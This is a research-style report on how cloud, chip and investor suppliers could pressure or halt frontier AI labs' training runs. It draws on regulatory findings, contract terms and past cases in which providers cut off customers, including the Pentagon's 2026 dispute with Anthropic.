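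Even with voting shares, neither company would control Anthropic. Control will rest with its founders and the trust that elects most of its board, and no supplier is part of that arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Microsoft's rights at OpenAI were also limited. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a British merger decision, they were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. Microsoft could no longer appoint a director, a right it had under its 2019 and 2021 agreements but never used. From December 2023 it could send a non-voting observer to board meetings, but it gave this up in July 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and OpenAI's non-profit parent kept the power to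 appoint the board.

### Power as a supplier

Microsoft gained more influence over OpenAI from supplying compute than from owning shares. The CMA found that this supply gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure", and that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control, which the law firm Macfarlanes lists from lowest to highest as "material influence", de facto control and legal control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control, meaning that it could determine OpenAI's policy rather than just affect it. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had not, partly because OpenAI had begun to rely less on Microsoft for compute.

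The published examples of Microsoft's influence are commercial. Microsoft's conduct as a supplier made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but the CMA redacted its description of that conduct. In early 2023, OpenAI also approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI found new investors, made a deal with Apple and developed its models independently.

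The CMA also examined Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In September 2024 it found that it could not review the Amazon partnership because Anthropic's UK business was too small. That decision therefore does not show how much influence Amazon had. Two months later, the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic could already rent computing power from both companies, while OpenAI had depended on Microsoft alone.

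The FTC study found other rights that vary between the partnerships:

- **Consultation:** at least one supplier's executives could advise the lab, and at least one supplier received advance notice of important decisions.
- **Exclusivity:** Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider.
- **Parity:** at least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
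- **Information:** suppliers received technical details of models, development methods, and financial data. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams.

Moving away from a supplier was also slow. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A lab trying to leave during a dispute might face similar work, particularly if it had written its software for one company's chips.

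Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since weakened. In January 2025, Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity was replaced with a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October. In April 2026, the companies reportedly agreed that OpenAI could offer its models and products on other platforms.

Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. 陆 estimates that OpenAI provided around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, which Microsoft might find harder to collect if it cut OpenAI off.

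### Does any published term cover a training decision?

A few published terms affect where a lab trains its models or how much compute it has for training, but none gives an investor a say over whether a particular run continues. The CMA found that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone divides its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products.

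One term from January 2025 does mention training. Microsoft allowed OpenAI to get extra capacity from other companies, which gave it more room to train, but required it to use some of that capacity primarily for training. At the time, Microsoft was keeping its exclusive right to host the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models, and the restriction probably protected that hosting business.

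In 2023, Amazon announced that, under its deal with Anthropic, the lab would train future models on Amazon's own chips. The FTC found that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. Such a deal gives the supplier some influence over the hardware used in a run, but not over the model's abilities or the tests it must pass.

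The conditions on new investment could even discourage a lab from pausing a training run. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, while Amazon's further investment depends on capacity. If Anthropic paused a run for three months because of a worrying test result, and its next model then came out late and it missed a revenue target, Google might be entitled to withhold money.

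A safety condition could still exist in the unpublished terms. The FTC blacked out the subject on which one supplier had a right to give input, and Anthropic's exhibits omit the exact revenue targets and many other commercial terms. Comparing documents from both sides doesn't help much. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but only four are named both in Anthropic's amended prospectus and in the other company's filings for 2026.

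Investing in a lab may help a supplier find out about a danger more than it helps the supplier stop it. A company that only rents out machines usually sees the size of a run, but an investor's engineer working inside the lab might hear about a failed safety test. But that engineer would probably be there to improve chips or software, and the partnership might not allow the supplier to use the information for anything else.

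### The investor's opposed incentives

If a supplier with a stake in a lab stops a training run, it loses rent and its shares in the lab may fall in value. But it also has more to lose than a supplier without a stake if the lab causes a disaster.

A simple calculation shows how these incentives compare. Let S be the value of the stake, d the share of that value the investor would lose by stopping the run, and L the lost rent. Let p be the probability that continuing would cause a disaster that made the stake worthless. An investor who cared only about these sums would stop the run if:

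pS > dS + L, or p > d + L/S

Google's 14% stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $135 billion when investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to Nolan. If stopping a run cut the stake's value by 10%, or $13.5 billion, and Google also lost $2.7 billion in rent, Google would want to stop the run only if the chance of disaster was above 12%.

Most people would think even a 1% chance of a disaster is far too high. The threshold in the example is so much higher because the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. A disaster could also damage Google's other businesses and lead to lawsuits. Counting those losses would lower the threshold, but most of the harm would still fall on others.

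The rewards for letting a lab continue are also easier to see than the risks. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investment in Anthropic. Its net profit that quarter was $62.6 billion. An executive who proposed cutting Anthropic off would have to explain to shareholders why Amazon should give up such gains to prevent something that might never happen.

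A supplier that invests in several labs has extra reasons to favour caution. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. If Anthropic paused a run and some of its customers moved to OpenAI, Amazon could recover part of its loss through its OpenAI stake. A disaster at either lab might also reduce the value of both. But an investor in both could use a safety concern as a pretext for helping the lab in which it had more money.

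### The supplier as a rival

According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may keep scarce compute for their own models and may also "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and compute needs that "could inform their competitive strategies".

The FTC found evidence for the warning about insight. One cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reports that Microsoft is now free to compete directly with OpenAI under their revised terms, and that it released seven models of its own in June.

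Microsoft's rivalry with OpenAI, like SpaceX's with Anthropic, makes the supplier's safety concerns harder to trust. If Microsoft paused OpenAI's machines because of a dangerous test result, leaving them idle instead of using them for its own models would make its motive easier for outsiders to judge.

A supplier with rights to the lab's technology might also continue the work itself. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", although Microsoft's licence at the time excluded some technology, including artificial general intelligence. Stopping OpenAI's run would not have removed the danger if Microsoft had then trained a similar model.

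### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Nadella said this during the clearest known test of a supplier's influence over who runs a lab. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive. The CMA found that the decision had nothing to do with the partnership, and that Microsoft learned of it less than an hour before the public did.

Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. On 20 November, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Microsoft publicly confirmed the next morning that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. By that evening, OpenAI had announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced.

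The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that he, his executives and the staff had each played an important part. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and those views were not decisive.

Microsoft's shares gave it no vote on the dismissal, so they contributed little directly. The staff's threat to leave was probably the strongest pressure on the board, and Microsoft's compute helped make that threat believable. Microsoft already ran the machines OpenAI trained its models on and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have expected to resume similar work there. A wealthy investor without data centres could have offered them salaries but not an equivalent place to train models.

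The CMA's decision, parts of which are redacted, records no threat by Microsoft to withhold compute or money from OpenAI. Microsoft influenced the outcome by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Such an offer can weaken a board that is trying to restrain a chief executive, because the executive can take the team to the supplier and continue the work there.

The dispute was not about a particular training run, so it doesn't show what Microsoft would have done if the board had dismissed Altman for refusing to stop one. Microsoft would still have had a financial reason to keep the team together. But if it had refused to hire the staff and promised its computers only to managers the board chose, the dismissal would have been much more likely to last.

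## What leverage do Nvidia and other chip suppliers have?

Nvidia can delay or shrink a lab's next training run by refusing to sell it chips, delivering them late or withholding finance. It can't stop a run on chips it has already sold, because they keep working without its help. Many labs rent Nvidia's chips from a cloud company, so Nvidia would have to persuade that company to act.

### How Nvidia allocates scarce chips

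Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described the company's queue for chips to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, because chips and data centres take a long time to build. A customer joins the queue by placing a purchase order, and Nvidia generally fills the earliest orders first. It may serve someone else first if the customer's data centre isn't ready. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder.

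In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz finds this account disingenuous. Even if it is accurate, Nvidia has some discretion because it decides whether a site is ready. Suppose a lab orders 50,000 chips for March and plans to start a training run in June. If Nvidia decided that other customers' buildings were further along and delayed the delivery until September, the run would start at least three months late. The lab could not easily tell whether Nvidia had another reason for the delay.

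Large cloud companies can plan for the queue better than start-ups can. Huang said they know Nvidia's product plans, the quantities and their own allocation in advance, according to Fortune (2024). They also get new chips early. By November 2026, Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, was shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to a summary of Nvidia's filing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Google got it early despite designing a rival chip, which is some evidence that Nvidia wasn't simply favouring companies it has invested in, such as CoreWeave and Nebius.

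None of Huang's criteria concerns what a customer will train, and Nvidia's safety framework covers only its own models. Huang told Patel that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners among labs, so refusing one on safety grounds would be a change of policy. Huang resigned in November 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Colette Kress, the finance chief and now interim chief executive, told analysts it was "business as usual".

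Nvidia could easily afford to refuse a small lab. Its quarterly report shows a net profit of $59.7 billion for the three months to July 2026, and during a shortage another customer would buy the chips. Refusing one of its largest buyers would be harder. In July, five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money Nvidia was owed. By November it had promised its own suppliers $390 billion, and it needs large buyers to cover that.

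### Competition inquiries into Nvidia

A refusal would carry more legal risk for Nvidia than for a cloud company, because Nvidia is more clearly dominant. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites estimates that Nvidia controls more than 90% of the data-centre GPU market. Counting Google's and Amazon's chips lowers its share, but Epoch AI's estimate of over 66% of computing capacity would still exceed the 50% at which the EU presumes dominance.

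In 2024 employees of several Nvidia customers feared that the company would charge them more or sell them fewer chips if they also bought from competitors such as AMD, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia faces US DOJ probe over complaints from rivals*. The US Department of Justice was investigating complaints about Nvidia at the time. Jim Keller, who runs a competing chip company, said that customers felt pressure to buy Nvidia's networking equipment to secure chips, but he did not think this was illegal. Fortune (2024) also quoted an analyst, Scott Bickley, who said that chip makers have always rationed supply through agreed schedules.

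This is evidence that customers fear punishment, not that Nvidia has punished them. But a customer that believes Nvidia might cut its allocation may comply with a request without being threatened.

Nvidia disclosed that authorities in the EU and China had asked about its efforts to allocate supply, according to Evertiq. The French competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and said in July 2026 that its investigation was nearing its end, but gave no date for a ruling (The Next Web, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority has also raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave, according to Tech Policy Press. On 4 December 2026, France hosted a meeting of the G7's competition authorities about the key inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence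 du G7*, 2026).

LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia could face an antitrust lawsuit over its schemes to help GPU cloud providers buy chips. LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026) reports that US officials are also asking whether Nvidia's hiring of executives from Groq, a smaller chip company, was a disguised takeover.

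While these inquiries are open, a lab that Nvidia refused to supply could complain to the agencies running them, and its complaint would be stronger if it had recently bought a competitor's chips.

### Nvidia's stakes in labs and GPU clouds

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended such investments as a way to make sure Nvidia's chips power all the top models (Fortune (2025)).

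| Recipient | Nvidia's support | Known condition or related promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $30 billion in shares and guarantees of up to $105 billion | A site in Ohio will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion in shares | Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips |
| Reflection AI | About $800 million in shares | None known |
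| Thinking Machines | Shares; sum undisclosed | The lab plans to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion in shares, besides a guarantee to buy unsold capacity | None known for the shares |
| GPU clouds in general | $32 billion of commitments | Clouds buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity on it |

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on Huang's interview, gives the same terms. By April 2026, Huang was describing an investment of about $30 billion. In July, Nvidia's binding commitments to buy shares in all companies totaled only $25 billion, so it was not firmly committed to investing the rest of the $100 billion in OpenAI.

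In August 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent and power bills for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is to lease 4.25 gigawatts there, more than twice the total capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia would have to pay after certain defaults by OpenAI. The guarantees start in phases as the buildings open, from about 2028, and end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

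The exclusivity clause could give Nvidia power over OpenAI's later training runs. If Nvidia stopped selling to OpenAI, the lab might be unable to fill a huge site with other suppliers' chips, unless one of the clause's exceptions covered a refusal. But refusing to sell could also leave Nvidia owing billions of dollars, because an empty site would earn OpenAI nothing and OpenAI might then miss its rent.

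Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 from investors including Nvidia and AMD. In March 2026 it announced the gigawatt plan and a further investment by Nvidia.

None of the published terms gives Nvidia a say over a lab's training. But before Nvidia helps to finance a company's data centre, it looks closely at the company, its plans and what the data centre needs, according to Osmonbekov's report of what Kress told analysts. Nvidia could add questions about safety to that review, and it would have the most influence before it signed the financing deal.

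Nvidia's agreements with GPU clouds could also make it cheaper for the clouds to refuse a lab. Nvidia commits to rent capacity, which the cloud can take back whenever another customer offers better terms. If a cloud turned away a dangerous customer, Nvidia might have to pay for some of the unused machines, although this is as unclear as it is under the CoreWeave guarantee.

### The SpaceX–Reflection deal

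Reflection AI, a two-year-old start-up that makes open models, began renting Nvidia's GB300 systems at SpaceX's Colossus II on 1 July 2026. It is due to pay about $6.3 billion by the end of 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, Constantin reports. Nvidia made the chips and reportedly invested about $800 million in Reflection in 2025, enough to pay the rent for a little over five months. Nvidia also invested in xAI before SpaceX took it over, so Nvidia may hold shares in SpaceX too.

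Suppose that on 5 December 2026 an Nvidia engineer who is helping Reflection with its software learns that a half-trained model has failed a serious safety test, and that the founders intend to continue. Huang told Patel that Nvidia assigns a very large number of engineers to AI labs, so this is plausible. Nvidia would have three ways to respond.

As the maker of the chips, it could do almost nothing. SpaceX owns them, and Reflection rents them from SpaceX.

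As an investor, Nvidia could object privately and decline to put in more money. Reflection owes $1.8 billion a year in rent and presumably needs to keep raising funds, so the founders would have to take this seriously. But they could finish the run first if they had enough cash.

Nvidia could also ask SpaceX to end the lease. Reflection's first three months are over, so if SpaceX gave notice on 5 December, Reflection would lose the machines on 5 March 2027. Nvidia could also threaten to delay SpaceX's next chips, which Musk needs for his planned expansion. But it would be threatening a very large customer over the conduct of a much smaller one, while competition authorities are already asking how Nvidia allocates supply.

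The notice period is a particular problem with an open model, because once Reflection publishes the parameters, anyone can copy them, and taking back the machines no longer helps. If the run had ten weeks left when SpaceX gave notice, Reflection could finish and publish the model before the notice ran out.

Nvidia's financial interest in Reflection would not be a serious obstacle to stopping a training run. Nvidia receives no rent from Reflection, and losing its entire $800 million stake would equal about 1.3% of one quarter's net profit. SpaceX would lose $150 million a month in rent until it found another tenant.

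### What control remains after a sale

After a sale, Nvidia keeps some legal rights and continues to supply support and software, mainly CUDA, which lets programs use its chips. Nvidia can terminate the standard CUDA licence if a customer breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within 30 days, or if Nvidia decides that continued use is no longer "commercially viable". The second ground is broad enough that Nvidia might try to use it against a dangerous lab. But the lab's installed copy would keep running without a licence, and Nvidia would have to go to court to stop it.

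Nvidia uses technical means to enforce one kind of licence. Its vGPU software, which divides a chip among several virtual machines, checks for a valid licence and reduces performance if it finds none. A large training run uses whole chips, so it does not need this software.

Withholding updates and engineers would hurt a lab more over time. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's software 50% faster, and sometimes two or three times faster. A lab that lost their help would keep the improvements it already had, but its next model might run less efficiently. It would also miss security fixes over the following months.

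Refusing repairs would barely slow a run. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory interrupted its Llama 3 training run on 16,384 Nvidia chips 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a different chip, which is unlikely, Meta would have lost 1.3% of the cluster. At the same rate, a 90-day run would lose about 2.2%. Many buyers also keep spares or get repairs from the company that built their servers.

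Nvidia opposes remote shutdown. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because attackers could find and exploit them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to stress this, since Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip it made for China.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that can show where a customer's chips are. Customers choose whether to install it, so a lab in a dispute with Nvidia could remove it. Location checks are designed mainly to detect smuggled chips. They would not help stop a dangerous run in Memphis or Ohio, where the chips' location is already known.

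For these reasons, a chip seller mostly has power over a lab's next training run. Even then, refusing to sell would take time to have much effect, because leading chips stay in use for frontier training for almost four years. The lab could keep training on the chips it had, though it would fall behind competitors with newer ones. To stop the lab from renting newer chips, Nvidia would also need the cooperation of the cloud companies that own them.

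### OpenAI's agreements with AMD and Cerebras

Smaller chip companies need large labs more than the labs need them. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips and gave it a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it takes delivery of the chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

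AMD was in effect paying OpenAI in shares to become a customer. If AMD refused, on safety grounds, to deliver the chips, OpenAI would lose the shares it had not yet earned, which gives AMD some leverage. But AMD would lose an order for more than three times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, as well as evidence that a leading lab trusts its chips.

OpenAI has even more power over Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips used mainly to run finished models. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* puts their agreement at $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. *Risk Factors*, a chapter of Cerebras's stock-market prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), discloses that the agreement restricts the company from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI. Cerebras has therefore agreed to refuse some labs for OpenAI's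 commercial benefit.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, almost twice Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million. If the agreement ends for any reason except an uncorrected material breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding loan immediately, and OpenAI could take control of the loan money still in the bank. A training run that Cerebras considered dangerous might not breach the agreement, so ending the agreement over one could leave Cerebras short of cash. OpenAI can end all or part of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late or its service falls far enough below the agreed standard.

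AWS has obtained similar terms from Cerebras, which agreed in March 2026 to give it some exclusivity and a warrant for up to 2.7 million shares. AWS earns the warrant mainly by buying more Cerebras products.

### Do rival chips help small labs as much as large ones?

Rival chips have weakened Nvidia's leverage mainly over the largest labs. Huang told Patel that the growth of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium was "100% Anthropic". He had an interest in making his competitors' success look like an exception, and Anthropic is not the only lab seeking alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI, also one of the richest labs, has deals with AMD and Cerebras.

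Moving to another type of chip requires engineers to rewrite and test software, and much of that cost is the same for a lab of any size. For example, 30 engineers at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year. That is 0.3% of a $10 billion compute budget and 1.7% of Reflection's rent, but 60% of a start-up's $50 million budget.

Switching chips may be getting easier. Patel suggested that AI is becoming good at writing the software needed to switch because a computer can easily check the results. If he is right, a small lab could soon move between chips with a few engineers.

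Chip suppliers can gain as much leverage from financing labs as from their software. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that Anthropic turned to Google and Amazon partly because they could invest billions of dollars in it when Nvidia could not, and that he would not make the same mistake again. A large lab can now use competing offers from these investors to negotiate better terms. A small lab with an offer from only one chip company will probably build its software around that company's chips.

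Switching from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs could leave a small lab more exposed to a cut-off. Every major cloud offers Nvidia's chips, so a lab that uses them can take its checkpoint to another provider. A lab that trains on Trainium depends mainly on AWS, and one that trains on TPUs depends mainly on Google. Either company could deny such a lab both chips and cloud service in a single decision.

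All of these chips depend on one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which also makes chips for AMD and Cerebras. Huang said that Nvidia has worked with TSMC for almost 30 years without a legal contract. TSMC could in principle restrict the supply of every leading accelerator, but it could not easily single out one lab because it sells to chip designers, not labs. A refusal to supply chips would also take months to affect a data centre.

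## When have providers cut off customers, and why?

In the best-known cases, providers cut off customers after a public scandal or government sanctions, and could justify the decision without looking at their customers' private files. Amazon removed WikiLeaks in 2010 and the social network Parler in 2021. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit and an Indian oil refiner. None of these customers was an AI lab, and none of the cut-offs stopped a training run. When the US government tried to turn suppliers against Anthropic in 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept working with the lab.

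### Amazon and WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, so WikiLeaks rented servers from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which could absorb more traffic. On 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about the site. Amazon removed the site from its servers the next day.

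Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted it to cut off WikiLeaks. It said WikiLeaks had broken Amazon's terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and to ensure that it injured nobody. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks could not have edited about 250,000 cables carefully enough to protect the people named in them.

WikiLeaks moved to servers in Europe within hours and did not sue Amazon. Payment companies also dropped WikiLeaks, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that one of them, Valitor, had broken its contract by refusing to process donations.

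### Amazon and Parler

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. AWS said Parler could not control posts encouraging violence and posed "a very real risk to public safety".

AWS relied on its acceptable-use policy, which at the time banned activities that "may be harmful to others". That wording would have applied to a dangerous training run much more clearly than the current, narrower policy does.

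Parler sued on 11 January and asked for an order restoring its service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. Her reasons, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), covered four points:

- **Contract:** Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke the policy, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Parler said it should have had 30 days to fix the problem, but another clause let AWS act immediately.
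- **Competition:** Parler had no evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter, whose main service AWS did not yet host.
- **Harm to Parler:** The company said it faced "extinction", but it also admitted that money could make up for much of the harm.
- **Public interest:** An order would have forced AWS to host more violent posts before Parler had a better system for removing them.

An AI lab would probably fight harder on the first point, because the judge could read Parler's posts, whereas a lab could deny that its training run broke any rule.

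On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). It returned with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after the cut-off. Parler blamed its difficulties partly on AWS's rejection, which it said had made other hosting companies wary of it, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. A provider that publicly refuses a lab could also make other suppliers wary, even without an agreement between them.

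### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

After interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. But it said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run by other companies.

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review, led by an outside law firm. On 25 September it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services, citing its ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

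In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Smith, explains that the reviewers used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not read the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledges that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy promises to customers.

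Microsoft could therefore use its records to confirm the amount and location of the storage, but it took outside sources to reveal what was in it. A provider investigating a training run would be in much the same position.

The decision affected only certain subscriptions, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith did not mention a notice period, but press coverage had given the unit seven weeks' warning. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS.

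Microsoft faced pressure from its staff as well as the press. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protesting the company's work for Israel. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had raised similar concerns with Google and Amazon. According to EFF, neither gave a substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

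### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 22 July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara four days earlier. Nayara said that Microsoft gave no warning, that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff, and that it had lost access to its own data.

On 28 July, Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services within about two days, before the court ruled, so the case did not establish whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them.

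Nayara was on an official sanctions list, so Microsoft did not need to investigate its conduct. Microsoft also risked penalties in Europe if it broke the sanctions. A lab under formal government sanctions might lose its machines just as quickly, even if its models were safe.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether a government can turn suppliers against a large lab. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic did not allow the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

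After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, that included renting machines to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so each would have had to choose between that work and Anthropic. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the policy "a death blow" in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought Nvidia, Amazon and Google would also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026).

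The formal orders that followed were much narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which excluded its products from contracts for national-security systems. A separate memo gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and applied the restriction to defence contractors' contracts. Neither order restricted what contractors sold to Anthropic.

#### What did the cloud companies do?

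Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence. Google reached the same conclusion, and Amazon said AWS customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026).

Those statements were about selling Claude to customers, not supplying Anthropic with compute. But Anthropic's access to compute also grew, through deals in April and May with Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which is itself a major military contractor.

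Microsoft went further and supported Anthropic in court. It said in its brief that the designation forced contractors to follow "vague and ill-defined directions", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Microsoft backs Anthropic, urging a judge to halt Pentagon’s actions*. Microsoft had its own interests in the case, because it sells Claude and could one day have a similar dispute with the Pentagon.

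The suppliers had to resist the literal ban for only about five weeks. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked both Hegseth's ban and the designation. Her order took effect a week later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). Some suppliers might have chosen differently if the ban had lasted a year and the Pentagon had begun to withhold contracts.

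Anthropic's customers were less steady than its suppliers. More than 100 business customers asked about the risks of dealing with the lab, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A government could therefore limit a lab's training even if no supplier cut the lab off, because a lab with less revenue can afford to rent fewer machines.

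#### How have the courts ruled?

The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon used two laws. In August, Lin ruled against the government on the first designation, which relied on a 2010 procurement law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, which covers sabotage and other covert acts.

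The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and did not defend the ban. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott" and pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce one quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

The second designation relied on a broader law from 2018. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order) and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could deny the Pentagon some of Claude's functions because it decides through training what Claude will and won't do, and that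 Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

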